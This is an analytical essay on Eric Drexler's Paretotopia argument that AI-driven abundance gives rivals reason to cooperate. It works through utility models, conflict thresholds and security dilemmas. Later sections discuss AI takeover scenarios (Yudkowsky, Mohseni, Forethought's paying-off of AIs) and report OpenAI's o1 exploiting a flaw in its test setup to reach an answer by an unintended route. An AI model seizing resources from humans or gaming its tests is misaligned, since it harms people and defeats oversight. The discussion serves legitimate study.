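# Eric Drexler's Paretotopia argument: abundant resources and the case for cooperation

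## What Drexler argued and what he assumed about AI

Paretotopia is the engineer Eric Drexler's name for a range of futures in which all, or nearly all, parties are much better off than they are today. His argument for aiming at such futures concerns rivals, above all rival states. Advanced AI could multiply the resources available to humanity, by a factor of a thousand in his usual example, within the period for which today's decision-makers plan. Even a modest share of that total would make its holder far richer than before. Taking nearly all of it would add comparatively little that the winner valued, and the attempt would risk a conflict in which the aggressor could lose everything. Rivals who expect this growth therefore have reason to agree on a division that each can accept.

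Drexler became known in the 1980s for nanotechnology, the idea of building materials and machines molecule by molecule. As early as 1986, he proposed a way to divide the resources of space. He later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of civilization.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. If two farms share a well, a new pump that doubles what each can draw is a Pareto improvement. So is a pump that helps only one farm and leaves the other's supply unchanged. Paretotopia requires the parties to gain a great deal, though Drexler allows a few exceptions to the rule that nobody ends up worse off.

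In a zero-sum game, whatever one party gains another loses. For example, when two countries divide a fixed fishing ground, each square mile one country gains is one the other loses. Growth does not end such conflicts, because the parties still have to divide the larger total, and each extra unit for one side is still a loss for the other. Drexler claims that the division then matters much less, for reasons given in the next section.

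The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach, which excludes galaxies that the expansion of space carries away too fast for any ship to catch. It includes the Sun, whose output of nearly 4 × 10²⁶ watts is about twenty trillion times what humanity now uses.

### Three texts

Drexler made the whole argument in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), at EA Global London, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited means. He went from the automation of research to a thousandfold expansion, marked Paretotopia on a graph of two parties' holdings, and spent much of the remaining time on how to get officials to consider such prospects before events forced them to. In the future he described, today's ranking of rich and poor would remain. He said he was serious that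 billionaires would build starships and the world's poorest would have only orbital spacecraft.

Drexler sets out the model of AI behind the talk most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length technical report he wrote between December 2016 and November 2018. None of its forty sections deals with sharing abundant resources. The word "Pareto" appears in three passages on other matters. In one, Drexler notes that rational agents can interact and still miss outcomes that would suit them all better. In the other two, he recommends Pareto criteria for AI systems that present options to human decision-makers. The closest he comes to the resource argument is a background assumption in the section on security, where he supposes that a civilization with advanced AI could mobilize "literally astronomical" resources to protect itself. He also asks how the interests of powerful, risk-averse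 actors might align, but leaves the question open. The report contributes to the Paretotopia argument its account of AI and its premise about security.

In August 2024 Drexler returned to the subject in an article with the same title as the talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. It contains a cleaner version of the resource model and little about political strategy. Drexler concedes that people care about status and about power over others, that a single formula for the value of wealth fits badly across enormous differences in wealth, and that great technological change will disrupt human affairs whatever anyone decides. He also asserts, without deriving this there, that parties with unequal resources can still be safe from one another.

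### From automated research to comprehensive services

Drexler asked his London audience where AI systems come from, because they come from research and development, which is itself a set of tasks. In the report, he argues that if advances in AI make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, a step at a time, they will also make it possible to automate and speed up every part of AI research, since the parts that people still do are human tasks.

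The deduction is valid, but it depends entirely on the supposition. Anyone who thinks that some human tasks will resist automation, such as choosing which research questions are worth asking, can reject the conclusion without contradiction. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". He argued that partial automation already makes each insight more useful, because machines can test it and combine it with other components more quickly.

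Drexler describes AI improving AI through the work of many tools and teams, whereas an older picture has one machine rewriting itself into a superintelligence and then acting on the world. In his account, one program searches for better network designs, another tunes the settings for training, and engineers combine the results to make better tools for the next year. No single system has to change itself, just as an industry can make better machine tools without any lathe rebuilding itself.

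Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client in bounded time and with bounded resources, such as translating a document, designing a spacecraft, or checking another system for faults. The collection of services becomes comprehensive when it includes developing new services, because a request that no existing system can meet then leads to the development of one that can. This is why Drexler told his audience that the C in CAIS takes the place of the G in AGI, artificial general intelligence. "Comprehensive" describes a limit that development approaches, and he sets no date for reaching it.

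Drexler's model of AI matters to his argument about resources because it leaves the bargaining to people and their institutions. He expects senior officials to keep making strategic decisions, since a system that can make an excellent decision can equally well offer them a list of excellent options. If he had assumed a single self-improving agent that outgrew everyone else, that agent would have had nobody to bargain with.

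However, the model does not imply that rivals will be comparably strong. Research could stay spread across many groups or concentrate in one, and Drexler notes that steep acceleration, if driven by proprietary tools, could open a wide gap between the leader and the rest. This is a problem for Paretotopia because the case for sharing relies heavily on the risk of trying to take most of the abundance. The rapid progress that would create the abundance might also produce a leader strong enough to take most of it at little risk.

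### Why the expansion has to be fast

Drexler extends his argument from comprehensive services to production. If AI can perform almost any human task, it can run mines, factories and building sites as well as laboratories, and productive capacity could rise by orders of magnitude. The factor of a thousand in both the talk and the 2024 article is an illustration, which he does not derive from an economic model. The report also gives no timetable. Drexler points out there that his account of recursive improvement needs no assumption about how quickly research tasks are automated. This strengthens his model of AI but leaves a gap in the argument for sharing, which depends on the pace of change.

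Global growth has typically been about 3.5% a year, the figure Drexler uses in the 2024 *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. At that rate a thousandfold increase takes ln 1000 / ln 1.035 ≈ 201 years, or ten doublings of about twenty years each, and no government plans that far ahead. Over a five-year plan the same growth comes to about 19%, so a state whose share of the total fell from half to two-fifths would end the five years poorer (0.4 × 1.188 ≈ 0.475, against 0.5 before). Each five-year period therefore looks much like a zero-sum game to the people in charge, and forty in a row can look that way even if everybody's descendants end up rich.

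The argument therefore needs a single decision that covers the whole expansion. Drexler says in the article that a series of small decisions is not the same as one decision about a transformative change. He also says that abundance changes incentives only if rivals foresee it. If it came unexpectedly, they would still be acting on their old expectations.

Output would have to grow by an average of 26% a year to increase a thousandfold in thirty years, by 41% a year to do so in twenty, and double every year to do so in ten. A smaller expansion would partly support Drexler's argument. Tenfold growth in thirty years takes about 8% a year, a rate the world as a whole has never come close to. China managed it for roughly three decades after 1980, while it was catching up with richer countries.

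### Faster research and physical production

Drexler could already point to working examples of only one step in the chain, the automation of AI research. His report lists programs from 2017 that searched for better neural-network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define the options the programs searched through. In an afterword, he adds that such progress kept exceeding his expectations.

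Automating part of the work may not speed research up much, because the remaining steps can limit the overall speed. If AI instantly completed tasks that take up a quarter of a project's time, the project would run 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast.

Advances in AI would take longer to raise physical production than to speed up AI research. Drexler separates basic AI research, whose products feed back into more research, from applications that act on the world. He makes this distinction for safety reasons, because people can supervise fast research from outside the loop, while many applications call for repeated trials and extensive human involvement. The distinction also matters for growth, since researchers can use a better training method as soon as they copy it, but a better factory design produces nothing until someone has the land, permits, steel, power and construction crew to build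 it. Medicine also faces delays because law and regulation typically require human oversight of experiments and treatment, as Drexler notes when he discusses automated biomedical research.

Faster research helps production indirectly, through cheaper designs and more capable robots. But for output to double every year, the world would have to roughly double its mines, power plants and factories every year, unless each became far more productive. Growth would also be limited by energy. If energy use rose in proportion to output, an economy a thousand times today's size would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than a tenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Drexler says physics and engineering allow energy on the scale of the solar system, 10²⁶ watts, and offers very cheap solar power as the version that policy-makers can discuss now. Some of the growth could also be in information, which one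 person can use without depriving another.

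## How a thousandfold increase changes the payoff from taking more

Drexler's case for sharing depends on a rival placing little value on a larger share of the expanded total. A short calculation based on his London graphs makes it easier to see which assumptions matter.

### Two parties and a growing total

Two parties, A and B, start with half a unit of resources each. The total grows from 1 to K, and the parties then divide it. Drexler compares no growth (K = 1), a 50% increase (K = 1.5), which he considers large for short-term growth, and a thousandfold increase (K = 1000).

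Drexler measures the utility of holdings on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling adds the same amount. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much utility as going from $100 million to $200 million. If utility is zero at the starting holding of 0.5 units, a party that ends up with x units has a utility of ln(x / 0.5), and each doubling adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

| Share of the total | K = 1 | K = 1.5 | K = 1000 |
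|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.99 | 7.50 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| 10% | −1.61 | −1.20 | 5.30 |

At K = 1.5, an equal division gives each party 0.75. If A takes 90% instead, B's holding falls from 0.5 to 0.15, a 70% loss that gives B strong reason to resist. At K = 1000, a tenth of the total is 100 units, or 200 times what B began with. A tenth of the total equals B's starting holding at K = 5, so above that level B gains even from a nine-to-one division.

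Drexler also pointed out a related reversal to his audience. A could take all of the growth and leave B its original half unit, or take 90% of the total. At K = 1.5, B does better if A takes only the growth. At K = 1000, B does far better if A takes 90%, because taking all of the growth would leave A with 99.95% of the total.

This part of the argument is the most secure because it compares quantities without relying on a theory of their value. If a party starts with half of all resources and the total grows a thousandfold, any share above 0.05% leaves it richer than before, and a share of 0.5% makes it ten times richer. Drexler infers that rivals with different ideas of fairness would find it easier to agree. That seems likely if they mainly want to be better off than they are now. However, a wide range of acceptable divisions also gives them more to bargain over, and each may hold out for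 the end it prefers.

### How much the larger share is worth

At K = 1.5, taking 90% more than doubles A's gain, from 0.41 to 0.99. At K = 1000 it raises the gain only from 6.91 to 7.50. Drexler concludes that the difference between half and 90% becomes relatively small, and the word "relatively" is essential. The difference is 0.59 in every column of the table:

ln(0.9K / 0.5) − ln(0.5K / 0.5) = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59.

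K cancels out, so a party that feels sure of its half has as much to gain from taking more in a world of abundance as in a world without growth. Even taking everything would be worth only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more than taking half, at any K. Growth changes only how the extra gain compares with the total gain. The extra 0.59 is 145% of the gain from equal sharing at K = 1.5 and 8.5% of it at K = 1000.

Drexler concedes in the fifth note to his 2024 article that a logarithmic utility function assigns the same value to every doubling. He asks the reader to imagine someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. In one scenario, that person either stays at $100,000 or goes up to $200,000, and in the other, goes up to either $100 million or $200 million. Most people would care far more about the difference in the first scenario. Drexler infers that the value people see in an outcome depends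 on what they have when they judge it. Rivals deciding before the expansion would judge from their present holdings, so the choice between two enormous fortunes would seem minor to them.

Drexler is probably right about how people would feel, but the example does not show that viewpoint is the cause. The value of extra money may diminish faster than the logarithm implies. Take the function u = 1 − 0.5/x, which is zero at the starting holding of x = 0.5 and can never exceed 1. Doubling the starting holding adds 0.5, whereas doubling a holding a thousand times as large adds 0.0005. At K = 1000, taking 90% instead of half adds only about 0.0004. With this function the extra gain itself shrinks, and Drexler's conclusion follows without any appeal to perspective.

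If the effect comes from viewpoint, it lasts only as long as that viewpoint does. Someone who has grown used to $100 million a year may see the next doubling much as they once saw the step from $100,000 to $200,000. They could then want to renegotiate a division that looked generous before the expansion. Drexler's reply therefore works best for an agreement that the parties make early and cannot easily undo. His example also concerns personal consumption, but governments want resources for other purposes too, including rank and military strength.

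The choice of utility function matters a great deal once survival is at stake. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI-driven growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, a figure he made up for illustration. With logarithmic utility, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries about a one in three chance of extinction. With a function of the same shape as 1 − 0.5/x, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction is 4%.

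Drexler could thus defend his claim about the extra share by adopting a function that flattens faster, but the parties would then have little reason to take risks to get from a hundredfold expansion to a thousandfold one. On the function 1 − 0.5/x, an equal share of a hundredfold expansion already brings 99% of the greatest possible utility, so the further step would add almost nothing.

### What a failed grab would cost

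Drexler also told his London audience that trying to take everything leaves the aggressor worse off on average once the risk of conflict is included. Whether this is true depends on the aggressor's chance of success and on what it has left if it fails.

Let A choose between a certain half of the enlarged total and an attempt to take 90%, which succeeds with probability p. Assume that a failed attempt wipes out the expansion and returns A to its starting holding, where utility is zero. With logarithmic utility, the attempt pays only if

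p > ln K / ln(1.8K).

This threshold is 41% at K = 1.5, 80% at K = 10, 89% at K = 100 and 92% at K = 1000. Without growth it is zero, because failure would leave A where it would have been anyway. The rise with K is the effect Drexler expects from abundance. At K = 1000, the extra 0.59 is small compared with 6.91, which matters because A would lose the whole 6.91 if it failed.

The result changes if the expansion survives the conflict. Suppose that if A fails, B takes 90% of the enlarged total and leaves A with 10%. A then gains 0.59 if it succeeds and loses 1.61 if it fails, whatever the value of K. The chance of success must therefore exceed 1.61 / (1.61 + 0.59), or 73%, for grabbing to be worthwhile, and a thousandfold increase deters A no more than a 50% increase would. In the logarithmic model, abundance discourages grabbing only if conflict endangers the expansion.

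A war that destroyed power stations and chip factories would endanger it. A sudden seizure of automated industry that left the machines running might not, and advanced AI could make such a seizure easier. Drexler gives global destruction as his example of what conflict could cost. But if failure means ruin, the fear of ruin does most of the deterring. Suppose a failed attempt left A with 1% of its starting holding. The threshold would be 89% with no growth at all, and the thousandfold increase would raise it only to 95%. (Logarithmic utility cannot handle complete ruin. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a tiny chance of losing everything would outweigh any possible gain.)

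Damage can deter even an aggressor that is certain to win. If the fighting destroys 45% of the enlarged total, an aggressor that takes 90% of what remains gets slightly less than half of the undamaged total. Anyone who prefers more to less would therefore choose half of the undamaged total over winning, whatever the growth factor K.

So far, A has been certain to receive its half if it cooperates. If A instead thinks there is only an 80% chance that B will keep the agreement, and a broken agreement also returns A to its starting holding, the threshold at K = 1000 falls from 92% to 74%. Doubt that the other side will keep the agreement can therefore cancel much of the deterrence that abundance provides.

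### Parties that value resources differently

Under linear utility, each extra unit adds the same value however much its holder already has. If failure returns A to its starting holding, the threshold at K = 1000 is 499.5 / 899.5, or about 56%. Further growth barely raises it, since it can never exceed five-ninths. The table compares the probability of success that A would need under the three utility functions.

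| Utility function | Failure returns A to its start, K = 1.5 | Failure returns A to its start, K = 1000 | Failure leaves A 10% of the enlarged total, any K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29% | 56% | 50% |
| Logarithmic | 41% | 92% | 73% |
| 1 − 0.5/x | 53% | 99.96% | 90% |

For two evenly matched parties that value resources linearly, the damage done by fighting would be the only reason in the payoffs to share instead. If the winner takes 90% and the loser keeps 10%, each can expect half on average from fighting, which is what it would get by sharing equally.

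Some total utilitarians value resources linearly. They judge an outcome by the sum of well-being in it, so if twice the resources can support twice as many happy lives, they count that as twice as good. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation studying the transition to advanced AI, adds that selfish people could have linear preferences too. Somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own galaxies the way others want to own rare coins.

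The essay also contains a more general challenge to Drexler. As people grow richer, they satisfy the wants with quickly diminishing returns and spend the rest of their money on wants whose returns diminish slowly. Someone whose preferences look logarithmic today might therefore value resources linearly after a thousandfold increase. To illustrate this in the model, let m be A's final holding as a multiple of its starting holding, and add a small linear term to A's logarithmic utility, making it ln m + 0.01(m − 1). At K = 1.5 the threshold is still 41%, so the change would not show in A's behaviour. The threshold climbs to about 82% near K = 40 and then falls to 66% at K = 1000. A fortyfold expansion would therefore discourage such a party from grabbing more than a thousandfold expansion would.

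It is uncertain how common such preferences are. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Great wealth has evidently not led most of them to spend nearly everything on others. But they may have other wants that diminish slowly, and their fortunes are tiny compared with the ones in question. The essay notes that the timing of a bargain therefore matters, because people who bargained now might settle for goods they can soon have enough of, but would be harder to satisfy once they were very rich. Like Drexler's note, this favours an early agreement.

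Some AI systems could also be linear valuers. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a system that wants as many paperclips as possible and can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate. If it has what it sees as a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and would get nothing if it failed, it will cooperate only in return for more than half of the universe. The paper contrasts this with a system whose utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. This function levels off so quickly that a few hundred dollars bring the system nearly all the utility it can get. It would cooperate for an offer of about $394 rather than take a 50% chance of ruling the universe, even if it thought it had only a 51% chance of being paid. If its utility levelled off 10,000 times more slowly, the offer would have to be about $3.94 million.

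Such a deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so it would not restrain a system that was nearly certain to win. Forethought also says developers should try to instil this kind of utility, rather than assuming that AI systems will have it anyway.

Drexler's argument is much stronger when wants level off this quickly. If A's utility is 1 − e^(−m), where m is again the multiple of its starting holding, and failure leaves it a tenth of the enlarged total, the threshold rises from 77% at K = 1.5 to 99.97% at K = 10. A tenth of a tenfold expansion meets most of A's wants and half of it meets practically all of them, so winning would add almost nothing. Abundance then removes the motive for grabbing even when conflict would leave the expansion intact. Drexler lists satiation as one of several additional factors, but for parties like this it could be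 enough to support his argument by itself.

A party with satiable wants could also easily strike a bargain with a linear one. At K = 1000, B, the satiable party, could accept 0.5% of the total, become ten times richer and have practically everything it wanted. A, the linear party, would keep 99.5%, more than the 90% it could have won by fighting.

The bargain requires A to have a reason to leave B its 0.5%. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans whose wants level off and an AI whose goal does not. If AI makes resources a thousand times more productive in human hands, humans need only 0.1% of the total to be as well off as they were before AI. But an AI that does not need humans, does not care about them and has nothing to fear from them would lose output by leaving them even that much. Growth reduces the share people need, but it doesn't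 give anyone a reason to leave it to them. In Mohseni's model, a reason could come from humans' ability to inflict losses on the AI greater than 0.1% of what it could produce with all the resources.

### A formal treatment with logarithmic returns

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, works out a version of Drexler's idea for a different setting. The agents in his model live in parts of the universe that can never affect one another, so they cannot talk, trade, enforce promises or attack. They cooperate because they reason alike, and each takes its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. When an agent spends some of its resources on the others' values, it learns that they are probably doing the same for it.

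The model also makes several simplifying assumptions. Each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the agents, and depends on their types, not their identities. All agents start from the same prior beliefs, and Treutlein admits the analysis could break if they don't. Everyone settles on the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without a deal. Nobody can seize anything, so the model doesn't cover deterrence, only how much the parties gain from a deal when returns to resources are logarithmic.

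Suppose there are two equally common types of agent with different values, and each agent has a billion units of resources. An agent that spends everything on its own values produces a utility of ln 10⁹ ≈ 20.7, while one that spends half produces 20.0. Each agent therefore loses 0.7 by giving half its resources to the other type's values, and it can expect agents of the other type to produce 20.0 for its own values in return. If each agent thinks any other is equally likely to be either type, the gain from cooperating is, by Treutlein's formula, 93% of what an agent could expect without cooperation. If utility grew with the square root of resources instead, giving up half would reduce the value produced by 29%, and the gain from cooperating would be only 41%.

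The difference is larger when agents doubt that the other type is common. If each agent thinks there is only a 25% chance that another agent is of the other type, the gain falls to 30% with logarithmic returns and 5% with square-root returns. At a 10% chance, the gains are 9% and 0.6%. With logarithmic returns and vast resources, the gain falls roughly in proportion to the probability, so a deal can remain worthwhile even when each party thinks it quite unlikely that the other exists.

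## What else must hold for rivals to cooperate

Rival states, unlike Treutlein's agents, can attack one another, and a thousandfold increase in wealth would let them build far more weapons. Drexler accepts this in his essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he writes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". To cooperate, rivals must also be able to live without outranking or ruling each other, keep their promises when power shifts, and each have enough strength to make a bargain worthwhile for the other.

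### Wealth that does not threaten others

In a security dilemma, one party's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which arms in response. For example, a country that deters invasion with missiles cannot easily prove that it would fire them only in retaliation. Its neighbour therefore builds missiles too, and both end up poorer and no safer.

Drexler proposes defensive stability as a solution to the security dilemma. Under this condition, parties can protect themselves but can't threaten others, even when their resources are unequal. *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that the dilemma is mildest when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and defence has the advantage.

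Section 32 of the 2019 report outlines how advanced AI could bring this about. The section is about AI agents that do not share human values, but Drexler wants the security services to be impartial, so they should also hold against a hostile state. AI systems would first compete in simulations, where one team would invent attacks and the other would devise defences. The attackers would have greater capabilities, and the defenders would have far more equipment. Society would then build the successful defences before anyone needed them. Surveillance would be used to estimate the most that untrustworthy parties could physically do, and security forces would use those estimates to block threats. Drexler expects good design to allow mild interventions, whereas crude security might require strict limits on what parties could own.

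Drexler calls this an abstract sketch, "not a map of a road or a destination". He sets aside questions of human perception and preference, and leaves open how to set and enforce security policy, how to entrench a constitutional order, how many different legal systems could coexist under it, and how the world would get there. These are serious gaps in the argument about rivals. A service that could inspect anyone's factories and stop anyone's attack would be the most powerful institution on Earth. If rivals could agree on who should run it, they would already have solved much of the problem that Drexler hopes abundance will ease.

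Unequal wealth makes defence harder for the poorer party. After a nine-to-one division of resources, each unit of its defence would have to stop nine units of attack if both parties put everything into arms. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) expects defenders to win by deploying on a massive scale, with verification to prevent new offensive weapons, without assuming that technology will favour defence unit for unit. Verified limits on the richer party's weapons would therefore matter more to the poorer party than its own new wealth. The parties could check these limits through what Drexler calls structured transparency, meaning negotiated arrangements that reveal particular facts, such as what a weapon can do, while protecting other secrets.

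### Rank and power over others

Positional goods, such as status, are valued for the rank they confer, so growth cannot give them to everyone. Drexler says in the 2024 article that abundance can ease rivalry over such goods "to some degree", because large gaps in wealth become compatible with high living standards for all. That may satisfy people who would accept a low rank if they lived comfortably, but it offers little to two states that both want to be first.

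The logarithmic model can include rank. Suppose A cares equally about its own holding and about the ratio of its holding to B's:

u = ½ ln(A's holding / 0.5) + ½ ln(A's holding / B's holding).

Taking 90% instead of half raises the ratio from 1 to 9 at any level of growth. At K = 1000, if failure returns both parties to their starting holdings, the chance of success A needs to make a grab worthwhile falls from 92% to 71%. A party that cared only about the ratio would gain nothing from shared growth and would attempt a grab with any chance of success.

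In London, Drexler predicted that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd. He may be right about the fish and gas, but governments also care about sovereignty and control of shipping routes. In a note to the 2024 article, he concedes that the causes of war have become considerably more independent of competition for resources, and that the effects of this competition would persist even if it vanished. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he adds that his payoffs may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or reclaiming sacred soil. He replies, half-seriously, that each side could enjoy having thwarted the other's supposed plans for world domination.

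Drexler writes that power over others "remains problematic". No amount of growth lets two parties each rule the other. He hopes to protect the weaker party by defensive means, since a state that nobody can coerce has less to fear from a richer neighbour. Such defences do less for citizens under surveillance by their own government. Drexler's example of strong protection is AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and steps in to stop engineered pandemics. He acknowledges that this capacity to intervene raises dystopian prospects, but leaves them to be addressed as part of the wider problem of governing transparency and power.

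### Promises across a shift in power

James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war is costly, some peaceful division should suit both sides better than fighting. If each side has an even chance of winning and would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting, each can expect 40% from war. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. Fearon asks why rational governments still fight. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal it will later have the power to break.

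Suppose that two rivals in Drexler's setting, A and B, are equally strong today, but A is about to pull far ahead. B has a 50% chance of winning a war now and a 10% chance later. The total will grow to 1,000 units, but war would destroy 100 of them, and the loser would keep only the half unit it has today. With logarithmic utility, fighting now is worth as much to B as a guaranteed √(900 × 0.5) ≈ 21 units, or about 2% of the total. As Drexler expects, abundance means that a small guaranteed share is enough to satisfy B.

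But once A is dominant, fighting is worth only 900^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 1.06 units to B, and A doesn't need to offer more. B would be twice as rich as it is today but would still have preferred to attack while it could. A might sincerely promise 21 units now, but B has no reason to believe it. A also can't hand over the units in advance, because it owns only half a unit. Greater growth makes the problem worse, since more of what the parties are bargaining over lies in the future.

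Two possible remedies are to give B a lasting stake in the machines that produce the growth, or defences that A cannot later overcome. But Drexler expects large-scale defensive systems to arrive last, after secure software, structured transparency and greatly expanded production, so the balance of power could shift before they are ready.

Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, recognises the danger that a state which thinks it is losing might strike first, perhaps with an offshore nuclear explosion at high altitude that disables data centres without directly killing anyone. He puts some of his hope in uncertainty. Neither side can know what the other has developed in secret or stolen, or how untested weapons would perform, so neither can be confident of winning.

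Fearon also argues that uncertainty can cause wars, because states have private information about their strength and reasons to bluff about it. If both sides in the earlier example thought they had a 70% chance of winning, each would demand at least 60% of the prize, and no division could satisfy both. The uncertainty in Drexler's argument restrains rivals only if it makes them cautious.

### A larger prize and more arms

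Economists often model conflict as a contest in which each side's share of the prize equals its share of the spending on fighting. If A spends a and B spends b on a prize worth V, A ends up with

V × a / (a + b) − a.

A does best where one more unit of spending brings in one more unit of the prize, which happens when V × b / (a + b)² = 1. B faces the same problem, so a = b = V/4. Each side spends a quarter of the prize to get half of it, so together they spend half its value. If the prize grows a thousandfold, so does the spending.

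Logarithmic utility does not help here because it discourages gambles, and in this version of the model spending buys a guaranteed share. Anyone who prefers more to less will choose the spending that leaves the largest net holding, however little they value the last unit. The model supports a pessimistic reading of abundance, although it assumes that arms stay as effective as they are at the start.

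An equal division without arms would give each side V/2, twice its net gain from the contest. But if B stopped spending, A could take nearly everything by spending very little. The agreement would therefore have to limit arms in a way each side could verify, or defences would have to make attack useless. If military strength still determined who got what, each side would keep spending V/4 even if they never fought.

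### Parties with nothing to bargain with

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting the development of superintelligent AI, considers a weaker party with nothing to offer in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He disputes the claim that such machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to use. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so machines that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77, and argues that being able to afford it does not by itself give Arnault a reason to pay.

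Gains from trade do not guarantee that the weaker party survives. Two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and the other needs 50. Trade cuts this to 25 and 45 hours. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. After cars replaced horses, feeding a horse was not always profitable, even if it could still work. Likewise, people could pay for the sunlight they need only if they produced more with it, by the machines' standards, than the machines could.

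Yudkowsky stresses that he is refuting only the inference that Earth is safe because the solar system is large. An AI that cared about people would not need a large solar system to keep them alive, because human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts in total, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Drexler's argument also relies on what an aggressor could lose, not just on the amount of resources available. But a superintelligence with nothing to fear would lose nothing by taking everything, as in Mohseni's model.

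Drexler denies that advanced AI must have wants of this kind. In the 2019 report, he argues that a system of AI services need not act as a single agent, and that bounded tasks need not create a drive to acquire resources. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) adds that evolution eliminated organisms that failed to preserve themselves, whereas training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, without making the system's own survival part of the objective. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing.

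Drexler's claim is weaker than his title suggests. He accepts that language models learn patterns of ambition and self-preservation from human writing and can reproduce them. Commercial pressure, training through extended interaction, and designs that maintain goals over time could also produce systems that pursue their own goals. He calls these risks contingent because they depend on how people build and govern the systems. If such agents appear, he relies on the prepared defences in section 32.

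Yudkowsky expects companies to build persistent systems because these solve harder problems and make more money. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. In a hacking test, the server that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found another fault in the test setup, used it to start a new copy of the server, and made that copy print the answer. The example partly supports both views, since o1 had a narrow goal and showed no sign of any other, but reached it by a route its testers had not intended. Developers who train for persistence would have to keep it within the limits of the task, and neither argument shows how reliably they could do so.

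Even if Drexler is right about AI, the people who control it have their own goals. A government or company far ahead of everyone else might have as little need to bargain as Yudkowsky's machines. The 2019 report distinguishes abilities that are enormous by today's standards from abilities that greatly exceed those of the rest of the world combined. Drexler argues that advanced AI guarantees only the first, so no one party will necessarily be able to dictate terms. The outcome therefore depends on how evenly the abilities spread.

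### Agreements prepared in advance

Drexler's political strategy depends on track-two diplomacy, unofficial talks where academics, retired officials and others explore ideas that governments are not ready to negotiate. In 2018 he proposed that participants start from assumptions officials already find plausible, work out policies that rival institutions, including the US military and the Chinese Communist Party, could accept, and draft agreements. When a "hard shove" from reality discredited existing policy, leaders would have an alternative ready, and each institution would know that the others had considered it too.

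*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, one of Drexler's later essays, develops the plan as a late pivot, in which states keep competing while analysts prepare contingency plans for defensive systems and verification. Drexler thinks the eventual change in military forces could take years, or possibly months. The plan is politically realistic because today's leaders would have to do little. But one side could pull ahead during the wait, and it would then have less reason to pivot.

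*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* proposes early cooperation on verification methods, safety standards and defensive uses of AI, which would be useful even if the rivalry continued. *Coercive Cooperation* deals with a rival that refuses to cooperate. Drexler attributes this refusal to ignorance of what is feasible, military institutions organised around winning, and fear that the other side will exploit any concession. He recommends pressuring the rival to accept an arrangement that would benefit both sides.

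Drexler uses invented payoffs to illustrate the choice two rival states face. If both seek defensive stability, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each could get either 100 or −100. Drexler says that well-informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. In a single simultaneous choice, however, each state does better by seeking domination. Against a cooperative rival it gets 100 instead of 95, and against an aggressive one it gets a chance at 100 instead of a certain −100.

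Verification could reverse this. Suppose the rival has a probability q of detecting the attempt in time to respond in kind. Each side would then have an even chance of 100 or −100, which averages zero. The attempt is therefore worth 100(1 − q), so cooperation is better if q exceeds 5%. If leaders valued victory at 200, the even chance after detection would average 50 instead of zero, and q would have to exceed 70%. If the material difference between winning and sharing is as small as Drexler argues, even weak verification can be enough, but only for rivals who do not greatly value victory for its own sake.

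Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat promises a punishment that may also hurt the state that carries it out, while a warning describes what would happen anyway, such as the dangers of a continued arms race. He also says that if a state understood that mutual security was feasible and still rejected it, this would signal possible hostile intent, and its rival would naturally arm further. This could restart the security dilemma, because a government that doubts the new defences will work may look from outside just like one that plans to attack.

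### The Overton window in 2026

The Overton window is the range of ideas that a community takes seriously at a given time. In 2018 Drexler said that explosive growth in AI, the resulting expansion of production and the possibility of benign security systems all lay outside the window for policy discussion. Talks between the United States and China in 2026 provide a partial test.

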